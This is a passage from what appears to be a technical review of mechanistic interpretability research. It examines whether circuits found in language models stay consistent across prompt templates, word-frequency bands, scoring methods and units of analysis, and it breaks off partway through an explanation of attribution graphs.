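For each task they took 1,000 prompts in a mixture of templates and used CEAP to score every edge on every prompt. They ranked the edges by absolute score and used UMAP to plot each prompt's ranking as a point on a plane, with similar rankings close together. They also built a circuit for each prompt and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. All the circuits in one comparison had the same target size, large enough to reproduce the model's behaviour with an average error below 20%.

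On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also found that circuits varied with the template on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is less certain, because even circuits of 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges, missed more than 20% of the behaviour.

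The templates may explain the split. The agreement task has 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version. In nine of them, the noun that the verb agrees with comes early, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", so an attention head has to carry the noun's number to the end of the prompt. In the other six, that noun is the last word, as in "The teachers the parent" (which could continue "knows"). There the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the last word, so patching can't find any path that carries information from earlier words. If the two groups follow this division, their overlap should be low. The groups would also differ by more than wording, since these two examples aren't paraphrases of each other.

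The greater-than task doesn't test rewording, because all its prompts use the sentence "The [noun] lasted from the year 13xy to the year 13". Its "templates" are labelled by the tens digit x. The circuits for digits 1 to 9 form a smooth continuum instead of separate clusters, which shows that the path shifts with the number in the prompt.

### A circuit that gives the wrong verb

Wu, Tonin and Cevher give one example of a circuit from one sentence being applied to another. The scores below are the probability of the right verbs minus that of the wrong ones.

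| | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Circuit found on this prompt | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Circuit found on the other prompt | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the second sentence, the circuit from the first makes the wrong verbs more likely than the right ones. Wu, Tonin and Cevher write that this circuit should encourage plural verbs but encourages singular ones. Their list of templates implies the reverse, which would still be a failure. "The teachers the parent" needs a singular verb, so a negative score means that the circuit favored plural verbs.

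It is less clear whether the circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction. Edges outside the circuit carry their values from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. A circuit that transmitted nothing useful would therefore leave the model close to its score on that prompt, which is probably negative. Wu, Tonin and Cevher don't report that score, so −0.224 could mean that the circuit did harm or had no effect. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to edit the circuit, because an edit that makes the model worse on a new sentence is a much bigger problem than one that has no effect.

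The failure also occurs in only one direction, since the circuit from "The teachers the parent" kept 73% of the model's score on the sentence about senators.

### Sparse models don't merge their templates

A model with fewer nonzero weights might have to use the same circuit for every wording of a task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested this on Python code models that Leo Gao and colleagues had trained with most weights fixed at zero. The two tasks were closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and predicting what follows "else" as opposed to "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges.

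As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the average Jaccard index between circuits from different templates rose from 0.306 to 0.342 on the quotation task and from 0.363 to 0.450 on the other. But the overlap between circuits for the two unrelated tasks rose about as much. Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest that a sparser model may use the same components for more purposes, without merging its procedures for the different templates. The overlap may also have risen partly because a model with fewer nonzero weights has fewer edges that can matter, so any two of its circuits are likely to share more of them.

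The two ordinary dense models had average indices of 0.375 and 0.369 on the quotation task, higher than any sparse model. On the other task, only the two sparsest models had more overlap between templates than at least one of the dense models. When the training also forced most activations to zero, the overlap fell further. These results give little reason to expect that sparsity makes circuits independent of wording, though it may make them smaller and easier to read.

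### Tracing signals without a corrupted prompt

All of these circuits depend on a choice of corrupted prompt, which changes along with the template. The tracing method of Franco and colleagues, called ACC++, avoids that choice by asking why each attention head attends where it does. A head's attention score for a pair of tokens d and s is

score(d, s) = x_d · Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the residual stream at the two tokens and Ω is a fixed matrix for that head. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into a set of paired directions, one for each token. The residual stream is itself a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the score becomes a sum with one term for every combination of an earlier component and a direction. Franco and colleagues call each of these combinations a signal. They then trace a circuit as follows:

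1. Start from the components that write towards the answer directly.
2. For each head among them, use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal adds to the head's attention on the token it attends to.
3. Remove the strongest signals one by one, recalculating the attention each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit.
4. Repeat from the heads that sent those signals.

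For IOI, the threshold is two and a half times an even share of attention, or 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head could attend to. At the fifteenth token of a prompt, it is 0.17. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and it affects the size of the circuit. The method doesn't trace what made an MLP block produce its signal.

Franco and colleagues applied the method to 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two orders of the names. They kept the prompts that the model answered correctly and clustered the circuits by their Jaccard distance (one minus the index), counting two edges as the same only if they used the same direction. The results differed by model:

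- In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording within them.
- In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters that matched the wordings, with little sign of a division by name order.
- In Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, neither name order nor wording divided the circuits cleanly. Franco and colleagues think that the model responds to finer details of the prompt.

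So the path depends on the wording in all three models in some sense, but an evaluator couldn't tell from one model which rewordings would matter in another.

### The same heads with different signals

Franco and colleagues compared the signals that each head received in the most typical circuit from each cluster, to see what separates the clusters. In GPT-2 small, head 5.9 received almost the same signals in both name orders. Heads 3.2 and 4.7 received similar signals, although 3.2 appeared in one order and 4.7 in the other. But the signals to name mover 9.9 at the final token pointed in partly opposite directions in the two orders.

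One of the two typical prompts was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, wrote a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 attended to "Kelly" because the two signals matched. This wouldn't work for "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the answer, "Justin", is the first item in the pair. For that prompt, head 9.9 used more general signals about repeated and parallel structures.

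This account of why name order matters is plausible, but it rests on one typical prompt per cluster and on a language model's descriptions of the signals. In a larger sample, Franco and colleagues found that such descriptions distinguished a signal's strongest examples from random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small and only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

In Pythia-160M, most heads carried the same signals for a prompt about two people working at a store as for one about two people commuting to a station. But "commuting to" puts a second "to" in the sentence, which the model has to distinguish from the one before the answer. In that prompt, head 4.5 also marked the later "to" as the start of a noun phrase, an extra step created by the small change in wording.

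Franco and colleagues also translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese for mGPT, a multilingual model. Mostly the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, because some signals were specific to a language. Languages with more similar grammar had more similar circuits (correlation of 0.83), but with only six language pairs this is suggestive at best.

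### Why averaged circuits look more stable

These results seem to conflict with the average index of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues measured after paraphrasing their prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over a dataset, while the studies above compared circuits for single prompts. Suppose the model relies on ten edges for template A and ten others for template B, and each template supplies half of the prompts. Each edge scores 1 on its own template and 0 on the other, and the cutoff is 0.3. Two single-prompt circuits from different templates then have an index of 0. Averaged over the whole dataset, all 20 edges score 0.5 and pass the cutoff, so the search returns the same circuit every time and the index is 1.

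The averaged circuit is stable only while the mix of templates stays the same. If paraphrasing changed the mix to 80% A and 20% B, the edges for B would average 0.2 and drop out of the circuit, and the index would fall to 0.5.

Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher point out that such datasets usually mix templates. Méloux and colleagues paraphrased IOI and greater-than but not subject-verb agreement, because its prompts are so simple, though GPT-2 small's circuits split most sharply on that task. On IOI, GPT-2 small's circuits depend much more on the order of the names than on the rest of the sentence, so paraphrases that kept the same balance of name orders would barely change the average.

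Circuit size may also affect the overlap between wordings. The averaged IOI circuit for GPT-2 small had about 20 edges, while the single-prompt circuits that Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared had up to 6,000. The few strongest edges, such as the one from a name mover to the output, are the most likely to appear under every wording. Averaged circuits can therefore have a high index even when the circuits for single prompts differ greatly.

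### Whether a complete circuit is out of reach

Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue against a comprehensive task circuit on the grounds that people can phrase a task in endless ways. That argument holds only if new templates keep producing new circuits, since endless wordings could still use a handful of paths. In GPT-2 small, 30 versions of the agreement templates produced two groups of circuits, as did 30 combinations of wording and name order in IOI. The evidence from Pythia-160M is less encouraging for a complete list of paths, because its circuits kept dividing as the wording changed. A researcher could test whether new templates keep producing new circuits by adding templates in batches and counting how many new groups appear. If the count levels off, a nearly complete list is possible.

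One circuit can also cover several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition and another for entity binding, a task in which the model reads which objects are in which boxes and must then name the object in one box. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size, found using an even mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the separate circuits. Nearly all of its edges also appeared in one or both of those circuits. A circuit that works on every known template is therefore quite feasible, but it may combine several mechanisms.

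Rai and colleagues also tested how well a circuit found on one variant of a task works on another. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs across three models. They counted a circuit as failing on another variant only if it performed worse than that variant's own circuit by more than the measurement noise.

| Result | Pairs |
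|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one of them does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

In 129 of the 136 pairs, at least one existing circuit covered both variants, which counts against the idea that every rewording needs its own circuit. But the test was lenient, because each circuit kept 5% of the model's edges, or about 50,000 in the Llama model. In 93 pairs, a researcher who started from the wrong variant would have found a circuit that didn't cover the other one.

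The only part of the argument that still holds is the warning that an edit to a circuit may not carry over to untested wordings. Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest using the overlap between template circuits to measure confidence in such an edit, which seems sensible and doesn't require a complete circuit.

### Defining a task by its circuit

Their proposal to define a task by the circuit that its prompts share would avoid the problem. Rai and colleagues take a similar position and recommend looking for circuits for mechanisms instead of circuits for human-defined tasks. This is appealing because the model's computation would set the boundaries between tasks. For example, agreement with an early noun and agreement with the last word could turn out to be two tasks, even though a linguist would classify them as one.

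Deciding when two prompts engage the same circuit is difficult. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Rai and colleagues varied which item in a list of eight the entity-binding prompt asked about. Circuits for neighbouring positions had an index of 0.60 to 0.76, but those for the first and eighth positions had an index of 0.41. With a cutoff of 0.5, each position's circuit matches its neighbour's, but the first doesn't match the eighth, so any boundary between them would be the researcher's choice. The 86 pairs in which only one circuit carried over raise a similar problem, because whether two prompts engage the same circuit would depend on which prompt the researcher started from.

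Automatic grouping doesn't yet settle such cases. Rai and colleagues clustered prompts by their edge scores without using variant labels. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit carried over, the two variants fell into different clusters, and in four of the seven the clusters' circuits clearly specialised in different variants. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random ones. Most differences between variants are not sharp enough for this method to find.

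Low overlap is also an unreliable sign that two prompts belong to different tasks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two circuits that solve IOI perfectly but have an overlap index of only 0.041. Circuits for prompts in the same template usually resemble each other, so the differences between templates are unlikely to be accidents of the search. But if a model can do the same computation through almost entirely different edges, defining tasks by shared edges could split one task into several.

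## Whether different paths perform different computations

Overlap alone can't show whether two circuits compute the same thing. A more direct test is to run the circuit found under one condition on prompts from another. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with prompts of the same form that differed only in word frequency.

### Copying common and rare words

Their main task is literal sequence copying. Each prompt is a list of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the same five words again. The model should continue with the target. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the repeated five, so the model has no pattern to continue.

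The words fall into four frequency bands, based on how often each occurs in the text that EleutherAI used to train the Pythia models. Words in the middle of the lowest band occur about 2.4 times per million tokens, and those in the middle of the highest band about 100 times. Every prompt uses words from a single band. Each band has 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths, so neither length nor capital letters can explain a difference between bands. A control condition draws on all four bands in proportion to frequency.

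They ran ACDC on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times per condition with new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits. The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest did so only 30% to 67% of the time, so its results deserve less weight.

| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
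|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

By the Jaccard index, a measure of overlap, circuits for different bands differ considerably, especially in the larger models, but circuits from two searches on the same band differ nearly as much. The two overlap columns differ by 0.013 to 0.032. This gap is statistically reliable, so word frequency influences which edges ACDC keeps, but most of the difference between circuits would have appeared without any change of band.

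The circuits capture the behaviour. When Bayat Makou and colleagues corrupted a circuit's edges and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others. The circuits therefore can't be fully separate routes to the answer, because corrupting one would then leave the others working.

### Phantom specialization

A circuit works almost as well on other conditions as on its own, losing 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on average (last two columns of the table). Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for this mismatch, in which circuits look specialised for their bands but the differences in their edges don't correspond to differences in what they compute.

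One loss in Pythia-1.4B was larger than the averages suggest. Circuits from the two higher bands scored 71.7% on prompts from the two lower bands, where the lower bands' own circuits averaged about 83%. Lower-band circuits showed no loss on higher-band prompts (92.1% against about 91%). Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to circuit size, since the lower-band circuits have about 2,500 edges and the higher-band ones about 2,100. That is plausible, but an analyst who had only a higher-band circuit would still lose 11 points on rarer words.

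The edges found in all five conditions form a shared core, which includes most of the previous token heads and induction heads that copying is known to need. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend to the word to be copied are in this core. But the core alone recovered 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in that model, compared with 71% in Pythia-70M. Adding the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M. A search on one condition therefore returns a shared mechanism plus edges that the circuit can mostly do without.

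Another test added each band's "band-specific" edges to the core. In Pythia-1.4B this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others, a ratio of 97%. The ratio was 81% to 96% in the other models. Bayat Makou and colleagues define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but they appear to have added more. In all five models, the gain equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, as one would expect if they had added every edge outside the core, including those shared by two, three or four conditions. The result is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weak evidence about edges found in a single band.

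There are other reasons to think those edges matter little. Only about 1% of them turned up in all three searches, against 57% to 82% of the core edges. EAP-IG also ranked most of them too low to be included in a circuit of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the model has several workable routes for some signals, and that slight differences between prompts determine which route survives ACDC's one-by-one deletions. They acknowledge that they haven't shown the model contains independent pathways, which would require disabling the alternative circuits in turn. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searches for alternative circuits directly, penalising overlap between the circuits it returns.

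### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

These results depend on which connections the researcher leaves uncorrupted when testing a circuit. Suppose head A sends its output to 40 later components, and the circuit contains only the edge from A to B. Edge-level evaluation keeps the clean value on that edge and corrupts the other 39. Source-level evaluation keeps the clean value on all 40 because A belongs to the circuit, so it tests a much larger circuit than the one reported.

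In Pythia-1.4B, the core of edges found in all five conditions was 12.4% accurate when evaluated at edge level and 97.4% accurate at source level, a gap of 85 points. The gap was 22 points in Pythia-70M and grew with model size. A researcher who used only source-level evaluation would have concluded that the core was nearly complete.

Source-level evaluation also undermines comparisons between circuits. It treats two circuits with the same heads but different connections as the same circuit, so a transfer test between them is bound to succeed. Many published figures rest on similarly loose tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices researchers make when corrupting part of a model and shows that seven earlier studies made them differently. Wang and colleagues, for example, evaluated the IOI circuit by keeping or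 removing heads, so their figure of 87% is evidence about the 26 heads and not about particular edges between them.

### EAP-IG circuits of the same size

To check that ACDC wasn't responsible for the pattern, Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the comparison with EAP-IG. They ranked the edges by score and kept as many as the corresponding ACDC circuit had. In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach half of the model's accuracy.

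Selecting edges by simple ranking probably explains much of this result, because it can leave edges unconnected where a greedy search would not. The result therefore doesn't show that EAP-IG's scores are useless, but it matters for studies of stability because two EAP-IG circuits can overlap heavily while neither does the task.

The EAP-IG circuits never had an advantage of more than 4.6 points on their own band, and at some sizes the difference was reversed. The results for the small circuits are weak evidence, since a circuit that fails on its own prompts can't show whether a mechanism transfers. The larger circuits are better evidence, and their advantage was 0.8 to 4.6 points.

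### Swapping internal states between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues also used an interchange intervention, a test that doesn't involve circuits. They ran the full model on a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the last token with the stream from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. In the models above 70M, it did so at least 94% of the time. The success rate differed by at most 0.4 points between pairs of prompts from the same band and pairs from different bands.

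They present this as causal evidence that the model represents the bands interchangeably, but it shows little about the path to the answer. They made the swap at whichever layer gave the highest success rate, which was the final layer in Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M. Only a fixed calculation remains after that layer, so the swap must produce the second prompt's answer, however the model computed it. In the two largest models, only two layers remained after the swap. A test in the middle layers, where the model is still determining which word to copy, would give more evidence about the path.

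Word frequency did have one effect inside the models. Converting the residual stream into a prediction after every layer showed when each model's prediction became its final answer. This happened 61% to 72% of the way through the layers for the more common words and 78% to 90% of the way through for the rarer ones. The difference was largest in Pythia-1.4B. So the models may copy rare and common words by the same mechanism but reach the answer at different depths.

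### Subject-verb agreement

A smaller replication used prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". The corrupted prompt replaces "curtains" with "curtain". Here the frequency bands apply to the nouns, and the main comparison covers the three bands in which Bayat Makou and colleagues could match word length.

The average circuit had between 30 and 386 edges, depending on the model. Overlap was 0.54 to 0.84 between circuits from different bands and 0.59 to 0.91 between circuits from the same band. A circuit's advantage on its own band was 0.2 to 1.9 points and was statistically reliable only in Pythia-410M. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

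Low-frequency circuits were no longer consistently larger in this task, and in four of the five models high-frequency circuits transferred better than low-frequency ones. This supports the view that circuit size caused the lopsided transfer in the copying task. But every prompt has the same sentence frame, with the subject near the start, so the replication can't explain why GPT-2 small's agreement circuits fell into two groups when the template changed. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't repeat the interchange interventions, the EAP-IG comparison or the source-level evaluation on this task.

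### What the test could have missed

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected one that existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two distinct mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten small transformers they trained learned both rules. In six of those seven, disabling the attention heads after the first layer broke copying but not recall, while disabling the MLP blocks after the first layer broke recall but not copying.

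When they applied the whole procedure to these six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Each circuit was right 99.9% of the time on its own rule. On the other rule, it chose correctly between the two rules' answers only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

This control shows that the test can distinguish a mechanism that uses attention heads from one that uses MLP blocks, but not that it can detect subtler differences, such as between two ways of copying that use different heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues excluded the seventh model because its memorised rule also used attention, and that model might have been the harder and more realistic case.

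The copying experiment had an estimated 80% chance of detecting an own-condition advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The measured advantage, 1.6 to 2.9 points, was statistically reliable in all five models. The paper attributes it to the method of corrupting edges, because it vanished when the outside edges were set to zero. But zeroing the edges cut accuracy to below 0.4% in the three largest models, which left almost nothing to compare. Using average activations instead gave an advantage of about 5 to 7 points in those models, though it varied too much to be statistically reliable. A small amount of real specialisation is still possible.

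Accuracy is also a coarse measure. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that in the larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Circuits with these accuracies would match about that often even if their errors were unrelated. So although the circuits are equally accurate on average, they may fail on different prompts, which matters to anyone using a circuit to predict particular answers.

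The experiment could not detect two kinds of specialisation. The first is two bands using the same edge at different tokens, which the circuits would not show because ACDC made a single decision about each edge for the whole prompt. A check with EAP-IG scores found that the bands do differ slightly in where they use shared edges, but nobody ran a transfer test on circuits that record position. The second is the use of different features inside the same component. Franco and colleagues found a difference like this in an IOI name mover.

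Finally, varying word frequency changes a copying prompt only mildly, because the layout and the rule that gives the answer stay the same. Rewording a task can move the relevant word, add a competing one or change the grammar. Rai and colleagues' circuits often failed on other variants of the same task, which differed in more than word frequency. Phantom specialization is therefore a good reason to distrust overlap figures, but paths for different wordings may still perform different computations.

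### How to run a transfer test

The procedure works for any two or more conditions, such as wordings, languages or versions of a model whose components still correspond:

1. Extract a circuit under each condition with the same method and settings. Repeat this at least three times with fresh prompts.
2. Check at edge level that each circuit does the task on new prompts from its own condition. Discard the comparison if it doesn't.
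3. Run every circuit on new prompts from every condition, and put the scores in a grid with one row per circuit and one column per set of prompts.
4. Compare the scores within each column. Scores in the same row may differ only because some prompts are harder.
5. Compare any loss with the loss between repeated extractions under a single condition.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide a small example from Pythia-160M. They removed the ten distractors from the copying prompts and extracted a circuit for each version:

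| | Prompts without distractors | Prompts with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found without distractors | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit found with distractors | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The overlap between the circuits is only 0.539, but the one found with distractors scores higher on prompts both with and without distractors. On prompts with distractors, the other circuit scores 12 points lower than it does, probably because it lacks some useful edges. The other circuit's own score is only 2.3 points lower on prompts with distractors than on prompts without them.

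If the mechanisms really differ, the results should resemble those for the two-rule task, where each circuit has the best score in its own column by much more than the difference between repeated extractions. If only one circuit fails to transfer, the researcher should enlarge it and test it again before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

If a circuit transfers to another condition, its edges are sufficient there, but the model may not normally rely on them. A large circuit may contain two mechanisms, and a model with backup heads may have a second route. To check, a researcher can corrupt the circuit's edges in the full model and run it on the other condition's prompts. If the model still answers correctly, it has another path.

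## How the choice of unit affects stability

Most of the comparisons so far treat attention heads and MLP blocks as the smallest units of a model. Researchers can also split an MLP block into its individual neurons, or train an auxiliary network that splits the model's activations into thousands of learned features. The choice of unit affects stability because the same MLP block may appear in the circuit for every prompt while the neurons inside it that contribute to the output change from prompt to prompt.

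### Components and neurons on the same prompts

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted both kinds of circuit from the same prompts. They used five models with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions of Google's Gemma 2, two of Meta's Llama 3.2, and Qwen3. These models have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

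For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit then consists of the units that appear in at least half of the 1,000 prompt circuits. If Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i and S is the task circuit, their measure of consistency is

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, C, E}. A, B and C each appear in at least two circuits, so they form the task circuit. It covers all of the first circuit and two thirds of each of the others, so the average reuse is 0.78.

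The second measure tests whether a circuit belongs to its task in particular. Li and Subramani ablated a circuit by setting the output of every unit in it to zero, and recorded how far the model's accuracy fell on 200 new prompts. For a task A,

specificity gap = (drop on A from ablating A's circuit) − (average drop on A from ablating the other five circuits)

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 80 points, and ablating other tasks' circuits lowers it by 79 on average, then the addition circuit is barely specific to addition.

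| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same gap when average activations replace the zeros | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Components are therefore stable across the prompts of a task but hardly specific to it, while neurons are specific to the task but change from prompt to prompt. Both scoring methods and both ways of ablating show the same contrast. (Reuse itself changes during pretraining, as Li and Subramani found in OLMo-2-1B.)

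Neuron reuse is low but still far above chance. If every prompt picked a random tenth of the neurons, each neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits, none would reach 500, and reuse would be zero. A reuse of 3.9% means roughly 1,000 neurons recur, and ablating them usually did serious damage, though it did none in IOI. Some of the variation between prompts may also come from the scores, since Méloux and colleagues found that single-prompt effects vary strongly even under exact patching.

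### Stable because every task uses it

High reuse among components is harder to interpret, because a few components may rank near the top whatever the task. In Gemma 2 2B, each prompt's circuit has 24 components. Under EAP-IG, an average of 20 to 24 of these, depending on the task, are among the model's 26 MLP blocks. If each circuit contained 22 randomly chosen MLP blocks and two attention heads, every block would appear in about 85% of the circuits. The task circuit would then contain all 26 blocks, and reuse would be about 92%. Li and Subramani report reuse of 91% to 100% for this model, so most of it could arise simply because EAP-IG scores MLP blocks above heads.

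The same calculation applies to overlap between tasks. Two random selections of a tenth of a model's components have a Jaccard index of about 0.05, far below the observed average of 0.56 between the circuits of different tasks. But two random selections of 22 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks would have an index of about 0.73, and the indices for task circuits in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. In Llama-3.2-3B, the index was between a third and a half, compared with about 0.16 for random circuits with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. The Llama circuits therefore share more than chance predicts, but using a chance level of 0.05 would greatly exaggerate the excess.

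Not all of the consistency is an artefact of this kind. On average, 38.5% of a prompt's EAP-IG circuit consisted of components that appeared in the circuits for all 1,000 prompts, which random selection would almost never produce. This overlap does not show what those components do.

Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that all six task circuits share in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen are MLP blocks, which they did not analyse further. Of the three heads, one sends 76% of its attention to the start-of-text marker, as heads often do when they are doing very little. Another attends to the main content of the prompt, which is the digits in addition, the names in IOI and the words "true" and "false" in logic. A path through this head would be very stable under rewording, but it would be just as stable if the task changed from addition to IOI.

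Sharing components across tasks could be how a capable model ought to work, since general-purpose parts may let it handle new tasks. The apparent sharing may equally come from the size of the unit. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons (superposition), so two tasks that use entirely different information inside one MLP block will still appear to share a component.

Ablation identifies the components a task needs, but not how the task connects them. Rai and colleagues' addition circuit failed at entity binding when run on its own, so two tasks can depend on the same components and connect them differently. Even Li and Subramani's data include an exception, since ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

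Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random control with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks, to check that the circuit matters more than an arbitrary part of the model. No such control can exist for most EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models, because a circuit with 22 of the 26 MLP blocks leaves only four to draw from. The large effects of ablating these circuits probably show mainly that a model stops working when nearly all of its MLP blocks are ablated.

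A circuit made mostly of general-purpose parts may pass a transfer test between wordings, so the test should include an unrelated task as a control.

### The scoring method can matter more than the task

EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The circuits therefore differed more between methods than between tasks. The two methods' scores on the same prompt were weakly correlated (0.36).

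The circuits also differ in the kinds of component they contain. In Gemma 2 2B's IOI circuit, attention heads make up 5% of the components under EAP-IG and 81% under RelP. The RelP component circuits did much less damage when ablated, even though RelP's 81% is closer to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small, which consists entirely of heads.

### Features in place of neurons

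Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. Each feature is a learned direction that tends to represent one recognisable concept. If neurons are unstable because they mix concepts, features might be both specific and stable.

Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B with public SAEs that provide 16,000 features per layer. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while component reuse was above 90% on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and about zero for components. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and a tenth of the size (226 units on average versus 2,242), but only slightly more stable. Most of the improvement in stability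 came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. SAEs with four times as many features did not improve reuse on the three tasks tested.

On IOI, the model still got every answer right when Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts. When they ablated each prompt's own top features, the right name became at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The second ablation removed several times as many features, so the larger number may account for some of the damage. But their explanation is plausible, because a feature that stands for "Mary" has no role in a prompt about Alice and Tom. A path made of such features will change with the content of the prompt even if the procedure stays the same.

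### How an attribution graph works

The most detailed feature-level paths come from attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, developed at Anthropic, which traces how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

MLP blocks are the main obstacle, because their response to one input depends on all their other inputs. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to produce an MLP block's output from the block's input, using only a few active features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With x the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ are

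a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the matrices to keep ŷ close to the real output and penalizes having many features active at once.

The researcher then builds a graph for one prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation scales.
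2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features, and hold the recorded attention patterns and scales fixed.
3. Add an error node wherever the reconstruction differs from the real MLP output, so that the result matches the model exactly on this prompt.
4. Calculate the edges. The edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s times a fixed weight between them.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

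Freezing the nonlinear parts in step 2 makes the graph additive. If a feature receives 3.0 from one earlier feature, 1.0 from another and 0.5 from an error node, its input is exactly 4.5. Direct effects are therefore edges, and indirect effects are chains of edges. To measure the influence of all chains at once, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of each edge, scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The influence of every node on every other is then

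B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

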